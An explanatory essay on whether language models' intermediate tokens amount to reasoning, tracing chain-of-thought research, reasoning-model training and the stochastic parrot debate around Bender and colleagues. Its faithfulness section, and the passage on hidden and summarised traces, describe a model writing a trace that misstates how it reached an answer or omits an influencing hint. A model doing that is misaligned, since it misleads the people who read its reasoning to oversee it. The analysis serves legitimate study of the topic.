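# Whether intermediate tokens in language models function as reasoning, and the stochastic parrot debate

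## How language models produce intermediate tokens, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, companies have offered models that generate a long stretch of text before answering. That text often looks like a person's rough work, with false starts, checks and lines that begin with "wait". The companies call it "thinking" or "reasoning". More neutral names are "intermediate tokens" and "the trace". A trace that is in ordinary language and reads like worked steps is usually called a "chain of thought".

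Researchers disagree about whether a model's intermediate tokens carry out reasoning, describe reasoning that happens elsewhere in the network, or only resemble reasoning. This grew out of an older disagreement about whether language models work with meaning at all or are "stochastic parrots", as a 2021 paper called them.

### From text to tokens and back

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a comma. A program splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network passes these numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each of which turns one large set of numbers into another. Researchers call the numbers inside the network its activations. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the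 next token. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

A selection rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program appends that token to the input and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This loop is called autoregressive generation. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) breaks the loop into separate operations and points out that later passes use the sequence of tokens, not the characters rendered from it on the user's screen. In practice, the software also caches activations from earlier positions to avoid computing them again. The cache adds no information, since running the same tokens through the same network gives the same activations.

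A model uses the same number of layers for 2 + 2 as for a problem that takes a mathematician a week. If one pass through those layers is too little, the way to get more computation from the same network is to have it write more tokens. Each new token brings another pass, and all later passes can use what that token records.

Researchers often put this in a formula. Let x be the question, t the trace and y the answer. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *CRAFT*, a paper on small language models for mobile networks, write it as

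p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

The left side is the probability that the model, given the question, produces this trace and this answer. The right side is the probability of the trace given the question, multiplied by the probability of the answer given both the question and the trace. This order matches how the model generates text. It generates the trace t first, and t is part of the input when it generates the answer y, so the trace can influence the answer.

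However, the equation doesn't require the trace to affect the answer. It is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for every model, including one for which p(y | x, t) is the same whatever t is. We have to find out by experiment how much p(y | x, t) changes with t in a given model.

### One multiplication, four questions

If a user asks a language model for 17 × 23 and wants only the answer, the model has to compute 391 in a single forward pass, assuming for simplicity that 391 is one token. If the user lets it show its work, the model might write that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 3 = 51, and that the sum is 391. By the time it produces the final number, 340 and 51 are already in its input, so it only has to add them.

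This is a plausible account of why the trace helps, but it runs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

Whether the tokens raise accuracy is the easiest question to check. A researcher can give the model a thousand multiplication problems, with and without room for a trace, and count the right answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to calling traces "thinking" in *Position*, but they regard the gain in performance as beyond dispute. The gain is an average across problems. A large current model may well get 17 × 23 right with or without the tokens, in which case they don't improve its accuracy on that problem.

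Establishing whether the answer depends on the content of the trace is harder. An experimenter can stop the model after the second line, change 51 to 61, and let it continue. If it then answers 401, it used the changed number. If it still answers 391, it may have ignored the line or corrected the error, and a single trial cannot distinguish the two. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with four alternatives: the model's own trace, a correct trace supplied by the experimenter, a slightly corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. The irrelevant trace matters because extra tokens add forward passes whatever their content. If filler tokens, which are tokens without relevant content such as a row of dots, worked as well as 340 and 51, the benefit would come from the added computation and not from the arithmetic.

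Another question is whether the trace describes what produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. The product 391 may occur in the model's training data. The first pass could then in effect determine the answer, and the model could write 340 and 51 because worked solutions usually look like that. The arithmetic would be correct, but the trace would be post-hoc, giving a false account of where 391 came from. A trace can also be unfaithful when the answer does depend on it. For example, the model might use the 51 but not mention a hint in the prompt that had already made 391 more likely.

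The last question is whether any of this counts as reasoning, which measurements can't settle without a definition. Someone who requires only valid steps that lead to the conclusion is more likely to accept the multiplication as reasoning than someone who also requires the system to understand what a number is. Kambhampati and colleagues set aside "human-like reasoning" as hard to define and ask instead whether the prompt and the trace together lead to the solution in a way that one can follow logically.

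### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Training models to write intermediate steps began as a way to improve their arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models could write simple programs but failed at adding long numbers or predicting what a program would output. They attributed this partly to the fixed amount of computation in one forward pass. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write the intermediate steps into what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives 8, and finally the answer, 86.

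Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with one improved steadily with size. The task in their paper closest to 17 × 23 is evaluating short polynomials, which mixes multiplication and addition. Given four examples, a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. For a smaller model trained on the task, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when models had only 374 human-written programming tasks to learn from, the one that wrote out each program's intermediate states did worse, predicting the correct output 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the one that answered directly.

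The larger model in the polynomial test needed only four worked examples in its prompt, with no extra training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also used only prompting. They put eight solved word problems in the prompt, each with its steps written out in plain English, and the model imitated the format on a new problem. This more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems.

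The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a managed workspace whose entries later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as merely a list of intermediate values in order. This is a difference in format, since both techniques work by adding tokens to the sequence that the model processes in later passes.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the prompts worked. When they prompted models to write only dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, accuracy stayed near the baseline. The same happened when the chain of thought came after the answer. These results suggest that the content and position of the steps matter, but they apply only to models that were not trained to use dots. The team also read 50 traces that ended in correct answers and found that all but two were logically sound. Of 50 that ended in wrong answers,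 46% were sound apart from a minor mistake. Although the paper's title refers to reasoning, Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

Later the same year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that worked examples were not needed to improve accuracy. They added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final result. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. For comparison, they cite GSM8K results for Google's largest PaLM model of 17.9% when the prompt included examples that gave only the answers, and 56.9% when it included worked examples.

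Some of their other gains are smaller than they appear. On a yes-or-no task about whether a coin is still heads up, the baseline was 12.8%, far worse than guessing. It rose to 53.8% when the researchers changed only the wording used to extract the answer, so much of the apparent improvement to 91.4% came from formatting. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline only to 22.7%, so formatting explains little of that gain. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

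The next step was to train models to produce the trace. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not show how much the trace contributed.

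OpenAI published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published many, in Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For a first model, R1-Zero, the reward had two parts: one for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and one for putting the trace and the answer between the right markers. For each question the training procedure sampled 16 outputs and compared each one's reward r with the rest of the group:

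A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the question is 17 × 23, all 16 outputs follow the format, and 4 of them end in 391. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct output then gets A ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one A ≈ −0.58. When this method rewards only the outcome, it applies the same number to every token of an output, as Gajjar and Shah explain. A trace with 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 3 = 41 also adds up to 391, so training would reinforce its two false lines as much as the true lines of a sound trace. Errors that cancel like this must be rare, and training on many problems should favor correct arithmetic, but the reward does not require it. Kambhampati and colleagues base much of their case on this lack of any guarantee that the trace is correct.

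During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its traces grew longer, but they mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding traces and a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced accuracy. A separate reward for harmlessness covered the whole response, including the trace. These two rewards are exceptions to the rule that only the answer is rewarded, and R1's traces are readable partly because DeepSeek trained for that.

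Users of R1 can read the trace in full. OpenAI hid o1's trace and showed a summary written by a model instead. It cited competitive advantage, user experience, and a wish to monitor the raw trace for signs of manipulation, which in its view requires not training the trace on company policy or user preferences. Anthropic likewise tells developers who use its Claude models that the text they receive is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), however, lists the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning the full text and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries. Claude Mythos Preview returns no text by default and a summary on request, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Such summaries may misstate the trace, and the trace may itself misstate what the network did.

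### Reading and changing activations

An episode from DeepSeek's training shows why researchers also study a model's internal activations. Midway through an algebra problem, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of solving problems. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of inner state, whereas the model's next pass differs from the last only by one more token in its input. They are right about the input, but each pass also produces its own activations, and researchers can measure whether these change meaningfully around an "aha".

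A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A researcher records the activations h at some layer for many questions and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts a property such as whether the final answer is odd or even. If the probe also predicts well on new questions, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

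Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. The researcher adds that direction, v, to the activations during a forward pass, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the addition, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A large enough addition will disturb any network, so the result means little without a comparison against random directions of the same size.

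If a probe could detect the answer to 17 × 23 (391) at the end of the question, before the trace begins, that would strengthen the suspicion that the trace is post-hoc. It would not prove it, because the model might still rely on the written steps.

### How the three disputes connect

According to the parrot description, language models recombine linguistic forms by probability, without dealing in meaning. A trace would then be more recombined text, and its resemblance to human working would be no evidence of reasoning, because models are trained to produce text that resembles human text. In 2022 other researchers pointed to emergent abilities, which are absent in small models but appear in large ones, as a sign that scale matters. Wei and colleagues counted chain-of-thought prompting among these abilities. In their experiments it helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.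 Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

The argument now centres on traces, partly because the strongest results come from models that write them, and partly because experimenting on a trace is easier than testing a claim about meaning. Researchers can check a trace's lines, alter them or replace them with dots. Settling one of the three disputes would still not settle the others. A model could depend on every line of its trace without attaching meaning to any of them, as a pocket calculator depends on its stored digits. A model with a detailed internal representation of a problem could also write a trace that had little to do with that representation.

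## What the stochastic parrots paper said and how its authors read it now

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the costs of large language models and the text they learn from. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big and urged researchers to weigh the risks before building larger ones. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, as was her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major. The other two authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's AI ethics team when they wrote the paper.

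"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists twelve models from 2019 to early 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the largest, Google's Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion. Several of the paper's examples come from GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper came out more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, when nobody had yet trained models like these to write a long trace before answering. It barely mentions reasoning, though one sentence lists "commonsense reasoning" as something that certain benchmarks were meant to test.

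### Costs, training data and text nobody answers for

Bender and colleagues start with energy use, citing an estimate that training one Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure covers an automated search through many possible designs, which takes far more computation than an ordinary training run. One run of Google's BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also ask who is harmed, noting that people in the Maldives and Sudan suffer early from a warming climate, while nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

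The longest part of the argument concerns training data. Even a huge collection of web pages isn't a fair sample of humanity, because some people write far more of the web than others and developers then filter it. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. This may remove pornography, but the authors expect it to also remove some pages by LGBTQ people, who use some of those words about themselves.

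Developers had also documented little of this text. Bender and colleagues call it "documentation debt" when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterward. They propose that developers collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes harms that come from people reading a model's output. A model can repeat slurs and stereotypes from its training data, and extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with posts that seem to come from many like-minded people. In the paper's most striking case, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The error came from translation, not from a language model making up a post, but it supports the paper's narrower point that fluent output can hide an error. In all these cases, the paper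 says, synthetic text enters a conversation without any person or organization being accountable for it.

### The passage that introduces the parrot

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the phrase "stochastic parrot" about halfway through, where it explains why people take a model's output for meaningful text. The argument has two parts, one about models and one about readers.

The half about models starts from a view of language as a system of signs that each pair a form (sounds or letters) with a meaning. The training data contains only forms, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning, and any success on a language test must come from manipulating forms. Bender had argued this at length with Alexander Koller in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on two people's messages.

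The half of the argument about readers starts with ordinary conversation. When someone speaks to us, we work out what they mean by forming a rough picture of what they believe, what they want and what they think we already know. We do the same with a book by a stranger, and we can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine. The authors conclude that when GPT-3's output seems coherent, the coherence comes from the reader.

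They then define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, using "probabilistic information" about which forms go together but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender names two similar earlier phrases, the philosopher Regina Rini's "statistical parrot" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "randomized parrots".

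### The dispute with Google

The paper became famous before it was published. After the authors submitted it to a conference, Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or take the names of Google employees off it. She refused to do either without further discussion. She wrote to Megan Kacholia, a vice president, that she would plan to resign after a transition period if the company could not explain its request. On December 2, 2020, Google emailed her that it was "accepting her resignation". Gebru says Google fired her.

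Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press coverage starting the next day, three months before the conference. The published paper gives Mitchell's name as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and her affiliation as "The Aether". In her slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three more people not named on the paper: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

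Since then, the phrase has become less closely associated with the paper. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview with Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, attributes the phrase to one study and the warnings about bias and cost to another, although both come from the same fourteen-page paper.

### What Bender and Mitchell say in 2026

In a May 2026 post, Bender calls "stochastic parrot" a description, not an empirical hypothesis, so no experiment could disprove it. She still holds that the models only manipulate form, as she told El País. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that readers imagine a mind behind the models' text where none exists. She blames the companies for encouraging this illusion, for example by having chatbots write "I" and by showing the moving dots familiar from text messages.

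In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) extend this to the present dispute, listing "chain of thought" and "reasoning" among the terms that mislead people by describing software as if it had a mind. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names a loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove. McDermott said the programmer should call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands. This is a good reason to use a neutral name such as "intermediate tokens" while it is an open question whether they function as reasoning. It isn't evidence about the answer, since a loop called G0034 might still implement some part of understanding.

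Mitchell's March 2026 post is more conciliatory. She denies that AI systems are stochastic parrots and applies the phrase only to the language model inside them. For example, a chatbot that passes 17 × 23 to a calculator program and reports the result is doing something the 2021 definition doesn't cover, even if its language model is unchanged. Bender is unlikely to find this distinction helpful, because she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

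According to Mitchell, the phrase was meant to name a logical error. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models, which are fluent, are intelligent. The 2021 paper supports her account, since the pages around the definition are largely about readers. But showing that an argument is bad does not show that its conclusion is false. Someone who thinks a model can reason because it solves new problems, or because its activations track the steps of a proof, has not made this error.

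Both authors also reject the objection that models can't be parrots because they write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. The definition describes stitching pieces together, which normally produces something new, rather than copying whole texts. Mitchell writes that language models "parrot smaller spans of text" according to how probable each is as a continuation, and are not designed for verbatim playback.

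Another reply to the phrase is that people are parrots too. In December 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender answers in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse each other's phrases, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and because they want to communicate. This points to a real difference in how people use words, but it assumes that models lack that understanding and intent, so it doesn't help determine whether a particular model lacks them.

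### Seven claims under one name

People who call language models stochastic parrots often mean different things. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim (2026) separates seven versions of the claim and judges how each has fared. The last two columns give his verdicts in his terms.

| Version | What it claims about language models | Manheim's verdict at first | Manheim's verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|
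| Markovian | They are Markov chains over tokens | Never alive | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Wounded | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is of the wrong type for reasoning | Alive | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot genuinely update beliefs | Alive | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Alive | Ill |
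| Social normative | They have no accountability or social role | Alive | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient | Immortal but incorporeal | Unkillable |

The Markovian version takes some explaining. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Older language models, called n-gram models, were Markov chains of a simple kind. They counted word sequences in a large body of text and estimated

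p(next word | last few words) = count(last few words, then next word) / count(last few words)

A bare table of counts like this can complete "17 × 23 =" with 391 only if that exact sequence occurs in the training text. Manheim says the 2021 definition fits such models but not Transformers, which learn internal representations and handle sequences that were not in their training text.

He is right that a Transformer is not a table of counts. One of the n-gram models that Bender and colleagues mention stored 1.8 trillion sequences. A Transformer that reads 2,048 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^2,048 possible inputs, a number with more than 9,600 digits. No training data could fill a table of that size, so the network has to compute its probabilities in some other way.

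But his statement that language models are not Markovian is wrong in the strict mathematical sense. If the current state is the whole window of tokens, the next token depends on nothing else, and the model is a Markov chain. This doesn't count against the model, because the same is true of any computer with finite memory. The Markovian version is also a poor reading of the paper, which contrasts n-gram models, which look back five words or fewer, with Transformers, whose text seems coherent over whole paragraphs.

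Manheim reads the paper as combining the optimization-artifact, unreasoning and social normative versions. He judges the first two by how well recent models generalize, including in contest and research mathematics, and by research that finds partly coherent internal representations. This is reasonable evidence against brittleness but weaker evidence against the unreasoning version, which he concedes can survive if its defender has a specific requirement for reasoning in mind. His example is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, who thinks that reasoning needs explicit symbols such as variables and rules. That claim could turn out to be false. Manheim thinks a critic who can't name any requirement is really defending the spiritual version.

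The social normative version holds that reasoning is partly a matter of giving reasons to others and answering for them. Manheim calls it "caged" because it concerns a model's standing among people and not its abilities, so a model could reason flawlessly and still fail to qualify. A footnote in the 2021 paper goes further. Bender and colleagues suggest judging whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could therefore change the result by signing a contract that made it accountable, without changing the model.

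Manheim borrows the term "conflationary alliance" for people who share a slogan but mean different things by it. He complains that a critic who loses the argument over one version of the claim can switch to another without saying so. The ambiguity also helps the critics' opponents, who can refute the Markovian version, which few informed critics hold, and then claim to have refuted the whole stochastic parrot argument.

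His list omits the claim that words get their meaning from a connection to things outside language, although Bender's argument depends on that claim and he mentions the problem in a footnote.

### Whether a description can be wrong

Bender's May 2026 defence depends on the difference between a description and a hypothesis. This is fair as a point about names, since nobody can disprove a nickname. But the 2021 definition also describes how language models work, and examining the models could show that description to be inaccurate.

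At the time, Bender and colleagues treated the question of whether language models understand language as open to evidence. They wrote that models do well on language tests without actually understanding language, and that careful changes to the test data can show this, because scores fall once the changes remove superficial cues. If lower scores supported the claim, then a model that kept its score under the same changes would be at least weak evidence against it.

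Evidence can bear on some phrases of the definition more than others. The claim that models stitch together forms from their training data is hard to refute because it rules out so little. The reply about novel output depends on allowing the pieces to be small, and if a piece can be a single token, every English sentence is a recombination of familiar pieces, so the description fits a new proof as well as a page of nonsense.

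"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said that language models put linguistic forms together using "probabilistic information" about how they combine. In 2021 this was true by definition, because Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and the models they discussed were trained that way. The description fits reasoning models less well. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, which made the tokens that led to those answers more probable, whether or not they were the most likely continuation in text from the web. Such a model still chooses its tokens by probability, but the probabilities no longer reflect only how words combine in text that people wrote.

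"Haphazardly" is a claim about order, and it is easy to test. If a model chose words haphazardly in the ordinary sense, its early words would be unrelated to where the text was heading, and changing a number in a problem would not reliably change the answer to match. The word was a stretch even in 2021. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reprints a sample of GPT-3's output from a study by McGuffie and Newhouse, a series of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group that stays on its subject throughout. The paper calls the sample coherent and on-topic, then adds that the coherence is only apparent.

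The phrase "without any reference to meaning" is the hardest part of the definition to assess because it depends on what meaning is. Just before the definition, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that text from a language model lacks communicative intent, any model of the world, and any model of the reader's state of mind. If meaning requires intent in this sense, with someone accountable for what is said, then no test of the network's behavior or activations will settle whether its output has meaning. Researchers can, however, test for a model of the world by looking for one with linear probes and then changing it by steering to see whether the output follows. Some report finding such models in small networks trained only on sequences of moves in a board game.

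"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text "can't have been" grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. This argument has some force against intent. It does not rule out a world model, because a network might need to keep track of a situation to predict text about it, whether or not anyone ever shared a thought with it. To rule that out, Bender needs the stronger claim from her work with Koller, that no amount of training on form alone can lead a system to meaning.

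## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The claim that training on form alone can never lead to meaning comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). "NLU" is short for natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. The models they had in mind were BERT and GPT-2. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

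1. Understanding language means connecting linguistic forms to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. No learner can work out the connection from forms alone.
4. Therefore a model trained only on text does not understand language.

Bender and Koller say this holds in principle, so neither a larger model nor more text would help. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it far from obvious that such models could understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

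### What Bender and Koller mean by meaning

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, the set of pairs (e, i) such that someone can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use it. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener can tell from the conventional meaning only that the phrase refers to the emperor. To work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked into a coat, the listener also has to know about portraits of Napoleon and guess the photographer's intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the more common terms "speaker meaning" for what a person intends and "linguistic meaning" for what the words conventionally mean. Bender and Koller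 argue that a system trained only on text can learn neither.

For Bender and Koller, the thing outside language can be a bank account, a computer file system or a situation that exists only in the speaker's mind, as well as a physical object such as a coconut. They also treat arithmetic as a world of its own, so their argument applies to 17 × 23 too.

The argument has two well-known predecessors. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is about how symbols could get their meaning from other symbols, as if someone tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Searle assumed his room would pass any conversational test, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a test that is sensitive enough, which makes their argument easier to check.

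### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't visit the islands, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns, and over time he learns to predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and replies to A as if he were B.

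This may well work at first, because A and B mostly exchange small talk and O can produce new sentences like B's. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build one even if he had the parts. But he has noticed that B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with praise, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

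Finally a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller say he would fail the test at this point if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed the deception.

The small talk tests only whether O can carry on a familiar conversation, while the bear example tests whether he can say something useful about a new situation. Bender and Koller blame his failure on the missing link between words and things, but they add that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, so the example tests several abilities at once. Someone who has handled plenty of sticks might still think of nothing. If O wrote "tie the sharp stone to the longest stick", A would find the stone and the stick, so O mainly needs to know how "sharp", "tie" and "stick" relate to each other. The catapult example is a cleaner test of the missing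 link because O would have to pick up an actual coconut.

O has also read very little. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because he could listen for as long as he liked. This seems right about picking out a coconut but less convincing about the bear, because a model trained on much of the web has survival manuals in its training data, while O has read only two people's chatter.

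Bender and Koller tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. That prediction was wrong, because by 2022 Google's PaLM, which was also trained only to predict text, could solve more than half of the word problems in GSM8K, each of which takes several calculations.

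They expected O to fail because people keep producing new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many responses. But a system without understanding could learn a procedure instead of memorizing responses. For example, a system that has learned a procedure for addition can answer endless new sums without having stored any of them, whether or not it knows what a number is.

Bender and Koller considered a possible counterexample to their argument, a translation system that never sees a sentence paired with its translation. They wrote that if such a system became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested another interpretation, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, no result can disprove the prediction that a text-only system will fail some test.

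They also cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person played with them but not when they were exposed to recordings. This is decent evidence that children need interaction. But television pairs speech with pictures, so the children who watched it had more than form and still didn't learn. The studies therefore don't show that the children failed because they had only form, and they provide little evidence about a learner that reads billions of sentences.

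### Meaning as a word's place among other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the first premise. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory.

Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, bigger than a house, or made by ants out of pheromones. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps in advance, so the term can't get its meaning from a mental list of them. Roughly, a stamp is something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. If the meaning of "payment" changes, for example because credit cards are introduced, the meaning of "stamp" changes with it.

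People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so Piantadosi and Hill think a learner can infer those concepts from the text, much as physicists worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. In their view, the octopus has some parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, such as what one looks like. They compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew it was H₂O.

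Some of Piantadosi and Hill's other examples are compatible with Bender and Koller's view. They point out that "justice" and "king of San Francisco" have meaning without picking out any object. But Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, and people can have intents about things that don't exist. Bender and Koller also anticipated the general objection, and answered that relations among words leave out the purpose of language, which is to convey an intent. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a language model has structured internal states that cause its output, so its sentences express something. They also consider it probable that large models do some implicit planning, though this was a guess in 2022.

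This objection does undermine the conclusion. If meaning is conceptual role, the argument fails at its first step, and we can't conclude that a model understands nothing just because it has only seen text. Whether a particular model understands anything is still an open question. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers can't answer it from the training data or the architecture, and have to look at how the model's internal states relate to each other.

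The dictionary problem remains, however. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) defends a similar view using the work of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that we can define most words using other words but must take a few as given. A person may learn those few from experience, but it isn't clear how the octopus would. Borchmann thinks it is misguided to demand understanding from language models, since we don't ask a calculator to understand "1 + 2" before we use it. That's a good reason to use the models, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller's question, which was whether they understand.

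### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail is not about anyone. In the second, a student named Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. All he has read about Peano is one line, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

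Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better. According to a tradition that goes back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano himself. Similarly, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they mean elms when they say "elm", partly because they use the word for whatever the experts call elms.

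A language model trained on the line that Luke read has also received a word with that history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model's words can't refer because it gets only symbols as input. They think whether the words do refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use them, and it may also need a minimal intention to use words as that community does. They leave both questions open.

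This is a different question from Bender and Koller's, as Mandelkern and Linzen note. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn what its words are connected to, and Luke hasn't learned that. Similarly, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though he could never pick one out. The objection blocks the inference from "the model doesn't understand" to "its output is meaningless", but it doesn't challenge the conclusion about understanding.

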